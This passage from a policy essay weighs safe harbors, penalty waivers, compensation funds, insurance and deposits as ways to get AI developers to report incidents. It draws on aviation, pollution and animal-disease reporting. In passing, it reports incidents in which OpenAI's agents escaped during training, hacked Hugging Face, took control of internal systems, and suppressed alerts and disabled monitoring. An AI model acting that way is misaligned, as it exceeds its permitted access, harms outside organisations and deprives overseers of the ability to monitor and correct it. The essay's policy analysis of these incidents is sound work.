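A bar on using the report as evidence still protects a company after the incident becomes public. American hospitals have this protection for medical errors under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to an approved safety organisation, and a patient who sues generally can't obtain the analysis or use it in court. The patient can still use the medical records, because the law doesn't protect documents that the hospital keeps for other purposes.

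The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 applies the same principle to companies such as power and water utilities, which must report serious cyber incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours. Courts can't admit the report, or any drafts and notes written solely to prepare it, as evidence. Regulators generally can't base a penalty on information they have only from the report. Logs and internal messages remain available to anyone with a legal right to demand them.

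This would suit AI developers. Their lawyers would have less reason to remove everything useful from the first notice, and victims would keep the best evidence, the model's chain of thought, because it exists before anyone writes a report. In the cryptocurrency case, the wallet's owner could still ask a court for the passage in which the model considered whether it had permission to spend the money. However, a claimant who has read the report knows which logs to ask for, so the bar works better if the report is also confidential.

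### Waiving penalties: the example of aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), NASA removes the pilot's name from the report and sends the pilot a stamped strip as proof of filing.

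If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

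FAA rules also forbid the agency to use the reports themselves for enforcement, except for reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the names still attached.

Because ASRS excludes accidents, it is mainly a system for near misses. On the same terms, OpenAI could have had protection for the message board its staff saw in May, but probably not for the attack on Hugging Face. The five-year condition would also need to change. It is reasonable for one pilot, but a company that runs thousands of agents would use up its one exemption almost at once. A better version would deny protection for a repeat of a failure that the company had already promised to fix.

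The FAA's separate programme for airlines is closer to what an AI developer would need. The airline must report a violation immediately after finding it and before the FAA hears of it elsewhere, stop the violation, and agree on a lasting fix. The FAA then closes the case without a fine.

The United States Environmental Protection Agency makes a similar offer to polluters. If a company discloses a violation within 21 days of discovering it and meets several other conditions, the agency waives the part of the fine that reflects the violation's seriousness. It can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rules, and violations that caused serious actual harm don't qualify. A company that found the violation by chance, instead of through regular checks, gets a 75% reduction in that part of the fine instead of a full waiver. The difference gives companies a reason to look for violations,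 which a penalty for concealment can't do.

Denmark provides some of the best evidence that such waivers bring in more reports. A 2001 law gave pilots and air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported an incident within 72 hours, unless it involved an accident, sabotage or substance abuse. The law also made it an offence for them not to report and for officials to reveal a report. Naviair, the national air traffic service, received about 980 reports from its staff in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Much of the increase came from minor events that nobody had previously written down, but reports of aircraft passing too close to each other also rose, to between 40 and 50. Denmark introduced the protection and the penalties together, so their effects can't be separated using these figures.

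### Immunity from victims' claims

North Carolina also protects doctors who report a disease from civil or criminal liability for making the report. A patient can't sue the doctor for breach of confidence, but can still sue for a careless diagnosis. Laws that protect doctors for reporting in good faith therefore don't support the much broader immunity a developer might want, which would cover the harm its model caused.

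American vaccine makers have broad protection from claims. Since 1988, people injured by common childhood vaccines have had to apply to a federal compensation fund before they can sue a manufacturer. The protection doesn't depend on reporting, though a related provision requires doctors to report certain reactions. Congress could justify this protection partly because a tax on each dose pays the injured. An AI developer's victims have no such fund, so immunity would leave a company like Hugging Face to pay for the damage that another company's agents did. Guerrero and Innes also found that sweeping immunity was associated with more pollution, which is another reason to be wary of it.

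Victims that report an incident may also need protection. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's account of the attack revealed two flaws in its own software. One exposed passwords and other secrets, and the other let the agents run their own code. Hugging Face's customers could have used this disclosure as evidence against it, and OpenAI could have cited the flaws to reduce what it owed. A bar on using incident reports as evidence should therefore cover reports from victims as well as from developers.

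### Omicron and the limits of a promise

The International Health Regulations are also meant to protect countries that report. They require other governments to restrict travel and trade no more than necessary, and to base any extra measures on scientific evidence. A government that turns travellers away for more than 24 hours must explain its reasons to WHO, which can ask it to reconsider. WHO can't penalize a government that refuses.

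South Africa tested this protection in 2021, when its scientists found a heavily mutated coronavirus variant. The country reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it the next day. Within hours the British government said it would suspend flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November, and the United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries three days later. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that "excellent science should be applauded and not punished".

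The bans came too late to keep the variant out. Dutch health officials later found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States on 31 December, by which time the variant was spreading in both countries. WHO's emergency committee concluded in January that the bans had failed to limit its spread.

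It's understandable that some governments imposed travel bans in response to Omicron. They didn't yet know how dangerous the variant was, and delaying its arrival by a few days might have helped their hospitals prepare. Trading partners in Malani and Laxminarayan's model behave similarly. It's hard to know whether the bans made any government slower to report a later variant.

A safe harbor for AI has the same weakness, because it binds only the government that enacts it. A California law could stop the state from fining OpenAI over the Medicare portal, but Australia could still act, and customers anywhere could move to another company.

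### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 tests what happens to a developer that discloses without a comprehensive safe harbor. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and makes two claims, which no court has yet decided.

Neither of the state's two claims against OpenAI is for late reporting. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second claim is for public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users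 outweighs the testing's social value.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* mentions damages, but the complaint's title lists other remedies. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties for the two named defendants would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation. Counted that way, a million misled users would bring the penalties to $5 billion. An order to change its practices could also be expensive, since it might slow the company's research.

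Much of what the state alleges first came from OpenAI:

| Allegation | How it became known | Whether the state could prove it without OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the attack and OpenAI its own role | Largely, from Hugging Face's records |
| OpenAI missed or ignored earlier warnings | OpenAI's technical report | Only with internal alerts and messages |
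| Agents gained control of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's technical report | Only with internal records |
| Agents suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring | OpenAI's report in October | Only with internal records |
| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times | OpenAI told the state | Only with internal records |
| OpenAI gave misleading assurances about safety | OpenAI's public statements | The statements are public, but showing that they were false may need internal records |

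According to the Associated Press, the state's complaint also cites a paper OpenAI published in November, which found that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude from this that publishing research on the company's own failures is risky.

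Other states besides California have used OpenAI's disclosures. A subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post about it. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency and accountability from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Ruberry (2026) writes in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* that the company's legal risks from the incidents were growing after it alerted more than 100 organisations, each of which now knows it might have a claim.

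California could probably have sued over the attack even if OpenAI had said nothing, though. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions in its own investigation and had already found the name of an OpenAI server. But without OpenAI's disclosures, California would have known much less about the missed warnings and the other incidents.

### The answers OpenAI withheld

The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows of. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control by the time of the lawsuit, up from 19 on its page in mid-October. If all 27 are among the more than 80 that OpenAI admitted to the state, at least 53 are still unknown to the public.

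OpenAI had some reason to need time. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) dates the subpoena to 1 October, although some news reports put it in September. The state therefore sued about six and a half weeks after the subpoena, while OpenAI was still reviewing its logs. OpenAI may not have been able to give a full account by then. But a company that has counted more than 80 incidents should be able to list when each happened, what the agents reached and whether it had told the victim.

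Fear of other lawsuits may also have made OpenAI cautious. The Associated Press reported that at least eight states were already suing it, alleging that its chatbot harms children and adults. If OpenAI had given California a frank account of 80 incidents, other states and private claimants might have obtained it. Barring the use of such disclosures as evidence would remove part of this excuse for silence and make it more reasonable to penalise a company that still refused to answer.

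### Whether California is punishing disclosure

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that California seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that all the major developers have found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems, which partly supports his claim. But if disclosure alone had led to the lawsuit, California would have had reason to sue them too. OpenAI has more known incidents, and the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents. It has also published far more detail than Anthropic or Meta, which gave the state more information to use. Comparing the companies therefore can't establish whether the lawsuit resulted from the number and scale of OpenAI's incidents or from the detail of its disclosures.

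The claims are better evidence. California wants penalties for unsafe testing and for assurances that it considers misleading, and it would object to both even if Hugging Face or a journalist had uncovered everything. One allegation concerns an agent's escape during a training run on 20 September. California accepts that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but objects that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

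The lawsuit therefore looks more like a response to the incidents and incomplete disclosure than to disclosure itself. Incomplete disclosure may have affected the decision to sue, but neither claim is for obstruction, and a state that only wanted documents could have asked a court to enforce its subpoena.

The distinction may not reassure other developers much. A company deciding whether to publish will ask whether publication makes a lawsuit against it easier to win, and in this case it clearly did. But silence also carries legal risks. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

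The four protections would have changed this lawsuit less than one might expect:

- Confidentiality would not have covered OpenAI's technical report or research papers, because the company published them.
- A bar on evidence could have covered private notices to a regulator, but the state could still have demanded the logs and messages behind them.
- A penalty waiver could have removed some fines but not an order to change how OpenAI tests its models.
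- Immunity from victims' claims would have had no effect, because the state is the plaintiff.

It would be safer for a legislature to apply the bar on evidence only to the notice to the regulator and leave public statements open to challenge. If the bar also covered public reports, a company accused of misleading the public could publish the damaging facts in an incident report and then object when anyone quoted them in court.

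### Whoever does the damage should pay

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want developers to face more liability. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act soon after a Senate hearing on 30 September. MeriTalk reports that the bill would apply the federal anti-hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face criminal and civil liability if they didn't put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop violations.

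Hawley argues that companies whose agents cause havoc should be "on the hook for any damage that is caused" and that they would then have every incentive to make their products safe. This is a strong argument, because Hugging Face didn't agree to take part in OpenAI's test and OpenAI was much better placed to prevent the attack. Liability also gives developers a reason to spend money on containment, even where a regulator doesn't know which safeguards to require.

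The bill would affect reporting in two opposite ways. An incident report could prove that a developer knew what its agents could do, which would increase its legal risk in the next incident. But a developer would also be liable if it "had reason to know", so it gains less by not looking. A company that turned off its monitoring would still have to explain why it hadn't noticed its agents breaking into other computers.

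More liability, like a fine for the incident itself, makes hiding the incident more attractive. Suppose a liability law adds 200 to a developer's losses whenever an incident becomes known. In the earlier invented example, where an incident has a 30% chance of becoming known even if the developer hides it, the concealment penalty needed to make reporting the better choice for the developer rises from 213 to 680.

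Liability for near misses would make this worse. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for punitive damages in cases where an AI system did limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, since nobody could collect damages after the catastrophe itself. The economic rationale is good, but developers would owe the largest extra damages for the incidents that regulators most need to hear about.

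The proposals for AI safe harbors so far don't solve this problem either, because they reward other things:

- Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their products. In return, developers would have to publish how their models work and where they fail. Agents that escape during a test have no professional user, so the bill wouldn't cover them.
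- An early version of California's SB 813, also from 2025, offered a defence against injury claims to developers certified by an approved private body. A certificate shows that a company took precautions before an incident, not that it reported one afterwards.
- Researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a safe harbor in 2024 for outsiders who test AI models in good faith, so that companies couldn't sue them or close their accounts. It might lead to the discovery of more problems, but it doesn't reduce what a developer loses by reporting.

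American antitrust law offers a model for rewarding reporting without removing liability. Members of a price-fixing cartel normally owe their victims three times the victims' losses. Since 2004, a company that qualifies for leniency by confessing to the Justice Department and then helps the victims with their claims has owed only the actual losses from its own sales.

An AI law could work similarly, with ordinary damages for a developer that reports promptly and triple damages for one that hides the incident. If the liability in the example is 200 for a developer that reports and 600 for one caught hiding the incident, the necessary concealment penalty falls from 680 to 280. This approach is much better than immunity because the victim recovers the loss whether the developer reports or is caught.

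### A draft rule

A safe harbor would give a developer four protections in return for a prompt report. The regulator would keep the report confidential but could share the technical lesson without naming the developer. Courts and enforcement agencies could not use the report, or documents written only to prepare it, against the developer. The government would waive fines for near misses and reduce them for incidents that caused harm, but would still collect any money the developer had saved by neglecting safety. Victims could recover their actual losses but not punitive or multiplied damages.

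To qualify, the developer would have to:

1. send the first notice within 72 hours of the time when anyone working for it had reason to suspect an incident
2. warn each affected organisation as soon as it identifies it
3. stop the activity and preserve the logs
4. send updates at least every four weeks and answer the regulator's questions by an agreed date
5. show that it was monitoring all its training and testing when the incident happened.

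The safe harbor should cover voluntary reports as well as compulsory ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the European code sets deadlines, but none for an event like the German wiki incident. If the safe harbor covered only compulsory reports, it would not protect companies that disclose the less serious incidents that may give the earliest warning.

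A reduced fine would not be available in four situations:

- Someone died or suffered serious injury.
- The company intended the harm.
- Staff let the activity continue after learning that agents had entered an outside system.
- The incident repeated a failure that the company had already promised to fix.

The bar on evidence would still apply in these cases, since regulators most need an early, frank report when the harm is serious. The safe harbor would not cover misleading statements the company made to the public before the incident, so California could still bring that part of its case.

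A company would lose every protection, including the bar on evidence, if it lied in a report, deliberately left out an important fact, destroyed logs or refused to answer questions. It would keep them if it made an honest mistake in the first notice and corrected it promptly. A judge should decide whether the protection has lapsed, because an attorney general who wants to sue has an interest in finding that it has.

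OpenAI would have had mixed results under this rule. It would probably have missed the deadline for the first notice about the message board in May. It would not have qualified for protection over the attack on Hugging Face, because it was not monitoring all its tests. If it had the same 80 or so incidents today, it would have to choose between listing them in full with some protection and withholding details with none. Its choice would show its willingness to cooperate better than the present dispute does, since it may now be staying silent on good legal advice.

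The draft rule would also help less than the safe harbor in the earlier example, which reduced the cost of reporting from 100 to 60, because it lets victims recover their losses. Suppose the 100 consists of 40 in legal costs, 20 in damage to reputation and 40 in harm to the developer's competitive position. If victims' claims make up half the legal costs, the draft rule removes only the other 20. The penalty needed to deter concealment then falls from 213 to 147, instead of to 80.

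The safe harbor would reduce the damage to a developer's reputation from near misses that stay confidential, but would hardly reduce it for incidents that victims or journalists make public. It would not reduce the competitive disadvantage at all, because a developer that stops a training run to investigate still falls behind its rivals, even if nobody fines or sues it.

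## Paying for disclosure

Farmers who report disease also lose money in ways no safe harbor could prevent, and many governments pay an indemnity for part of the loss. In return, governments hope owners will report earlier and cooperate in killing animals that may still look healthy.

### Bird flu in the United States

The United States Department of Agriculture (USDA) pays poultry owners when officials kill a flock because of highly pathogenic avian influenza, a form of bird flu that spreads fast and is often fatal. It values birds and eggs from standard tables, updated yearly from market data. Payment takes about two to three weeks, and an owner who thinks the value is too low has 15 days to appeal. USDA also pays for killing, disposal and disinfection. It may not cover lost income or lost production, according to the California Department of Food and Agriculture's *2022 HPAI Indemnity Depopulation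 Disposal Infographic* (2022), an information sheet for farmers.

Payment rates can change a great deal. On 27 February 2025, the payment for a laying hen rose from about $7 to $16.94, which USDA (2025) describes as 2.41 times the previous rate. USDA's animal-health agency, APHIS, has since revised its values for 2026 and argues that clear, predictable payments support early reporting.

A farmer who reports late gets less, because USDA doesn't pay for birds that have already died of the disease. At the 2025 rate, a farm with 100,000 hens would receive about $1.69 million if the owner reported immediately. If 20,000 hens died before the owner reported, the payment would fall by about $339,000. This rewards prompt reporting without anyone having to prove when the owner first noticed something wrong. But an owner who has already lost most of the flock gains little by reporting.

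Many poultry farmers raise birds that belong to someone else, and they are often the first to see a sick one. The federal regulation *Highly pathogenic avian influenza; conditions for payment* (eCFR) sets out how such a grower can get a share of the indemnity when officials kill the birds. Officials divide the value of the grower's contract by its length in days and multiply by the number of days worked. If a 60-day contract is worth $30,000 and officials kill the birds on day 40, the grower's share is $20,000, minus anything the owner has already paid the grower. The owner gets the rest. Without this rule, a grower could lose the whole contract by reporting.

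During the 2014–15 outbreak, USDA initially paid full indemnity whether or not a farm had a biosecurity plan, which describes how the farm keeps disease out. From 2016, larger farms qualified for indemnity only if they stated that they had a plan and were following it. From 2018, state officials audited the plans at least every two years, mostly by reviewing paperwork.

These conditions did not prevent repeated infections. The Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024) reports $1.25 billion in indemnity and compensation by November 2024 for the outbreak that began in 2022. About $227 million of indemnity went to farms infected more than once. Of the 67 such commercial farms, 19 were infected at least three times. The $227 million apparently includes payments for first infections, so reinfections alone cost less. Some of these farms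 may also have been careful but unlucky, since wild birds were the main source of the virus.

USDA tightened the rules at the end of 2024. Under the version in force in June 2026, in eCFR's *Claims not allowed*, an owner can lose the indemnity in several ways:

- A larger farm had no approved biosecurity plan, or wasn't following it when the disease appeared.
- The owner broke quarantine.
- A larger farm that had already had the disease restocked during the same outbreak without passing a new audit.
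- A larger farm in the buffer zone around an outbreak brought in birds without a recent audit.
- The owner moved birds into an infected zone, and they caught the disease within 14 days of the end of restrictions there.

Inspectors normally visit farms that have already had the disease instead of relying on paperwork. Some farms, including egg farms with fewer than 75,000 hens, are exempt from the plan and the audits but are still subject to the quarantine and 14-day rules.

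Strict conditions for payment encourage care but can discourage reporting. A farmer who knows that the farm doesn't meet them expects no payment, so the scheme gives that farmer no added reason to report. Paying a smaller amount in such cases would preserve some of the incentive. An American rule for milder strains of bird flu did this by letting owners of large flocks outside the voluntary control programmes claim 25% of their costs, while most owners could claim all of them.

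### Australia's shared bill

Australia's governments and livestock industries agree in advance how to divide the cost of an outbreak. Animal Health Australia's *EADRA* (2026) is the current version of their Emergency Animal Disease Response Agreement. Governments pay all of the shared cost for diseases that mainly threaten people, such as rabies. They pay 80% for foot-and-mouth disease, 50% for African swine fever and 20% for equine influenza, and the affected industries pay the rest. The principle, according to Animal Health Australia's *EADRA cost sharing*, is that those who benefit from controlling a disease should contribute fairly.

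An industry raises its share through a levy on its producers. The federal government can pay that share at first and recover it from later levies, so farmers don't have to wait for the money. But some industry bodies that signed the agreements have no emergency levy yet, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Biosecurity Levies*.

Compensation doesn't cover lost profit, lost production, breach of contract or other indirect losses. A state can also withhold it from an owner who helped the disease spread by failing to report promptly or by breaking movement controls. According to Animal Health Australia, the agreement doesn't normally let a state share the cost of compensation in these cases, so a state that compensates a late reporter has to pay the full amount itself unless all the other parties agree to contribute.

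A separate agreement for plant pests can reimburse growers for the crops that officials destroy and, in some cases, for the time their land has to lie fallow. The fallow time is closer to what an AI developer loses when it stops work, although the loss from a delayed model is much harder to value.

### Whether payment produces reports

Norway has some of the most detailed evidence on what farmers think about compensation. In 2002, a single case of scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, meant that the whole flock was destroyed and the farm had to stay empty for two years. The government paid for the animals and the clean-up, and continued the farm's production subsidies during those two years.

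*Norwegian farmers' vigilance in reporting sheep showing scrapie-associated signs* (Hopp, Vatn and Jarp, 2007) analysed 1,973 anonymous responses to a survey sent to 3,000 sheep farmers that year. Of the respondents, 97% said they would report a suspected case, and 71% called government compensation very important. The paper concludes that farmers' willingness to report almost certainly depended on this compensation.

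The survey can't establish that, because every farmer in it already had compensation, leaving no comparison group. It also measured stated attitudes rather than observed reporting. Farmers answered a more specific question very differently. Listeriosis, a common infection, can look like scrapie, so farmers should treat a sheep as a scrapie suspect if it shows signs of listeriosis and doesn't recover. Only 21% said they would report such a sheep, while 51% would have a vet look at it again and the rest would cull it.

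Farmers' opinions about compensation made little difference to whether they said they would report the sheep. Of those who called compensation very important, 22% said they would, compared with 19% of the others. Knowledge of the signs of scrapie mattered more. Of farmers who recognised five signs, 29% said they would report, while none of those who recognised no signs did. Actual reports of suspected scrapie fell from 47 in 2000 to 39 in 2002, although Hopp and colleagues estimate that at least 800 sheep a year died after showing signs of a nervous disorder. Full compensation therefore did not produce full reporting, and farmers' failure to recognise the disease may have contributed more to the shortfall than money did.

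In Vietnam, compensation was slow. Delabouglise, Antoine‐Moussiaux and colleagues (2015), in *The Perceived Value of Passive Animal Health Surveillance*, interviewed farmers, traders, feed sellers and government vets in three provinces in 2012 and 2013. Farmers said that compensation for birds lost to avian influenza took from several months to more than a year, but many had bought feed on credit that they had to repay within two to four months.

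Farmers could also sell sick birds at once. In one province, they could get between a third and five-sixths of the market price for sick chickens above a certain weight. In another, python and crocodile farms bought sick and dead birds for 10–20% of the market price. The researchers asked 12 groups of farmers to divide 100 points among the things they might do if a disease suddenly killed more than half a flock. Eleven groups gave no points to reporting it to the authorities, and the twelfth gave eight.

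Suppose a flock is worth 100, the government offers 80 after a year, and a trader offers 60 today. For a farmer who pays 3% a month on debts, the government's 80 is worth about 56 today, so selling to the trader is the better choice. If the government paid within a month, its offer would be worth about 78.

Farmers were also reluctant to report because they expected news of an outbreak to lower prices for everyone, and some didn't want to be responsible for their neighbours' losses. Fourteen chicken farmers scored the reasons that affected their decision, giving their own finances a median of 37.5 points out of 100 and the effect on the market 28. This is a very small sample, and government vets attended some of the other interviews, which probably made farmers less frank.

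Vietnam's payments for African swine fever in 2019 had similar problems. Nguyen-Thi and colleagues describe three sets of rules that year. The first offered $1.64 a kilogram, well below the market price before the outbreak, and only to registered farms, which excluded the many small farms that had never registered. The second raised the payment to 80% of the market price for most pigs. The government then found it couldn't afford this, and the third cut the rate to $1.09 a kilogram, based on production costs.

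Early in the outbreak, Hanoi typically paid farmers from its own reserves within five to seven days. Hung Yen province had $4.3 million in reserve for losses of $20.4 million, so farmers there had to wait for money from the central government and didn't know when it would come. In a case study of one commune in Hung Yen, two farmers admitted they would try to sell suspect pigs cheaply before anyone confirmed the disease.

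The two farmers' admissions are believable because they could get the farmers into trouble, but they describe what the farmers would do rather than what they had done. A comparison of how quickly farmers in Hanoi and Hung Yen reported sick pigs would be much better evidence. The African meningitis study is stronger in this respect because it recorded what governments actually reported, but those governments received vaccines, not cash.

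### What an AI developer would be paid for

A compensation scheme for frontier developers would first have to define the loss, because AI incidents have no direct equivalent to a flock slaughtered to stop an outbreak. The closest would be a model that a regulator ordered the company to delete. None of the 2026 incidents is known to have led to such an order.

A paused training run has a measurable cost. If a company rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each (invented figures), two idle weeks cost about $67 million. An auditor could check the usage records and subtract whatever the company saved by using the chips for other work. But the company decides how long to investigate, so paying it for every idle day would reward it for taking longer.

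A delayed release is probably a bigger loss and is almost impossible to price. The company would have to show what it would have earned by releasing the product on a date it chose itself. Australia avoids this kind of argument by excluding lost profit.

Damage to victims is the easiest to value because they have bills for investigators, new passwords and repairs. Paying it would help a developer only if it reduced what the developer owed. The money could come from a fund or an insurer, while a deposit or a shared pause would change the developer's incentives in other ways:

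| Measure | Who pays | Effect on the developer's care | Effect on the competitive cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry fund for victims | All frontier developers, through a levy | Weakens it, unless the developer bears part of each claim | None |
| Insurance that requires prompt notice | The developer, through premiums | Weakens it, less so if premiums reflect precautions | Could cover idle time, but not lost ground |
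| Deposit that the developer forfeits for hiding an incident | The developer | Little change | None |
| Pause for rivals too | Rivals | Weakens it, because an incident no longer puts the developer behind | Removes much or all of it |

### A fund that pays victims

An industry fund would pay a victim's claim quickly and then recover some or all of the money from the developer responsible. For example, a developer that reported promptly would repay a quarter, and one that hid the incident would repay everything. Having to repay a quarter would still give developers that report promptly a reason to keep taking precautions, as in the Gramig model.

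In the earlier invented example, a developer that reported under the draft safe harbor lost 80, including 20 in victims' claims. With the fund, it would repay 5 of that 20 directly. If the industry had five equal contributors, it would also pay a fifth of the remaining 15, or 3, through the levy. Reporting would cost it 12 less, and the penalty needed to deter concealment would fall from 147 to 107. But the developer would bear only 8 of the 20 in claims, so it would have less reason to prevent the next incident. A higher levy for companies with poor monitoring would restore some of that incentive.

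The fund would probably increase disclosure more through victims than through developers. An organisation that finds an agent in its network has little reason to tell anyone if it expects only embarrassment. If it could claim its costs from the fund, it would have a reason to report, and developers would know that their incidents were more likely to be discovered. If this raised the detection probability from 0.3 to 0.4, the necessary penalty would fall to 50. Claims would need technical proof, because a company with an ordinary security problem might blame an AI agent to get paid.

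Vietnam's experience is a good reason to collect the money in advance in one national fund. When its provinces paid different rates for poultry in 2004, observers blamed the differences for infected birds being moved across provincial borders. If American states set up separate funds, developers might likewise test their models in whichever state required the smallest repayment. One large incident could also empty a fund with so few contributors. American nuclear operators face the same problem, and they must contribute more after an accident if the damage exceeds the responsible plant's insurance.

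### Insurance that requires prompt notice

Liability policies commonly require a company to notify its insurer promptly of anything that may lead to a claim. A company that waits can lose its cover, which gives it a financial reason to report quickly. In many American states, however, the insurer can refuse to pay because of late notice only if the delay harmed the insurer. The notice also goes to the insurer, not to the regulator or the victim. A law could require frontier developers to carry insurance and make cover depend on notifying the insurer, the regulator and the victim.

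An insurer can inspect a developer's precautions before selling it a policy, much as USDA's auditors inspect a farm before it restocks. It may do this better than a government office, since it loses its own money if it misses something. But it will raise the premium after a claim. If the insurer pays 15 of the developer's 20 in victims' claims and then adds 10 to future premiums, insurance saves a developer that reports only 5, and the necessary penalty falls only from 147 to 130. Drivers make the same calculation when they pay for small repairs themselves to protect their premiums. Near misses therefore need separate treatment, such as a rule that insurers can't raise a premium because of a near miss that the developer reported on time.

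Business interruption insurance can cover downtime after a cyberattack, usually after a waiting period. An insurer could offer similar cover for a paused training run, but that cover probably wouldn't extend to losses from falling behind a rival. Insurers also have very few past claims involving rogue agents, so early policies are likely to be expensive or have many exclusions.

### A deposit

A deposit works the opposite way, because the developer pays before any incident happens. It would pay the deposit when it began training a frontier model and get the money back, with interest, after about two years. If a hidden incident was discovered in that time, it would lose the money.

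The refund can't depend on having an incident to report, since this would punish developers that had none and encourage others to report trivial events. It could instead depend on filing a regular return in which the developer lists its incidents or states that it had none. The refund would also have to depend on adequate monitoring, to discourage developers from not looking for incidents.

In the formula, a forfeited deposit is a concealment penalty paid in advance. Reporting still costs the developer 80, and the deposit, like a fine, would have to exceed 147. The money is available to the regulator even if the developer has gone bankrupt, but honest companies also bear the cost of making a deposit. If the developer could earn 8% a year more on the money elsewhere, a deposit of 147 would cost it about 12 a year. A large developer could afford this more easily than a small one, which might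 therefore fall further behind.

The deposit doesn't make developers much less careful, because they still bear all the other costs of an incident.

### A pause for rivals too

Only a shared pause directly addresses the competitive cost, which is half of the remaining 80. If rivals paused for as long as the reporting developer, its loss would fall to 40 and the necessary penalty to 13. Combining the pause with the fund would make a penalty unnecessary in this example.

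Bird flu controls have a similar effect on farms near an outbreak, which may have to stop work even if their own birds are healthy. Pennsylvania's recovery fund, which received $75 million from the state, gives grants to farms with infected flocks and to those that pause because of infections nearby. About 300 owners have received a total of $15.9 million, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration’s Targeted Investments in Prevention, Response, Recovery Are Making a Difference*. Compensating rival AI developers in the same way would be far more expensive, and they would have an incentive to exaggerate their losses.

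A shared pause has worse problems than its cost. A developer that was behind could report a doubtful incident to make the leaders stop work. Rivals might press one another not to report, much as Vietnamese farmers feared being blamed for low prices if they reported an outbreak. Foreign developers could carry on unless their governments joined in. An agreement among competitors to stop work could also break antitrust law, so a government would probably have to order the pause.

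A short, compulsory check would avoid the worst of this. After a serious report, the regulator could give other developers three days to look for the same fault, and let each one resume the affected work as soon as it finished. Farms near an outbreak have to stop because they may have the disease too, and developers that run similar tests may have the same fault. The regulator, not the company that reported, would decide whether a check was necessary.

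This would also offset much less of the competitive loss. If the developer that reported paused for 14 days and its rivals for three, and its loss was proportional to the difference, the loss would fall by about 9 instead of 40, and the necessary penalty would be 118. A three-day pause is easier to justify to a company that has done nothing wrong, but it leaves the reporting developer 11 days behind.

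### The objection to paying rich companies

Many taxpayers would resent paying some of the world's richest companies for failures the companies caused themselves, and they would be right to object to compensation for idle chips and delayed releases. Livestock indemnity is justified because the state destroys a farmer's property, often including healthy animals, to protect other people. That justification does not apply to a developer that pauses to fix its own model, because the developer keeps the model.

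The objection is weaker against the fund, because developers would pay the levy and victims would receive the money. Australia's livestock industries already pay a share on similar terms. Developers might pass some of the levy on to their customers, but this is fairer than charging people who never use the products. Careful developers would have a more serious complaint, since they would help pay for harm caused by careless rivals. A levy based on each company's record would reduce this subsidy, but careful developers would have to accept some of it in return for the same protection.

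There is a better case for spending public money on the people who find incidents. In the Norwegian survey, 26% of farmers who considered a free examination of suspect animals very important said they would report the sick sheep, compared with 17% of other farmers. This is only an association, but free help costs the public little compared with an indemnity. If a public team had offered to examine server logs for free, the moderator of the German wiki could have sent it the logs, and the team might have traced the posts to OpenAI's agents months before the outside researchers published their findings.

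## Opening protected channels

A public team that reads logs for free is useful only if people who notice something odd know about it and aren't afraid to call. Protected channels are meant for these people and can bring in a report even when the developer would rather say nothing, which no indemnity or safe harbor can do.

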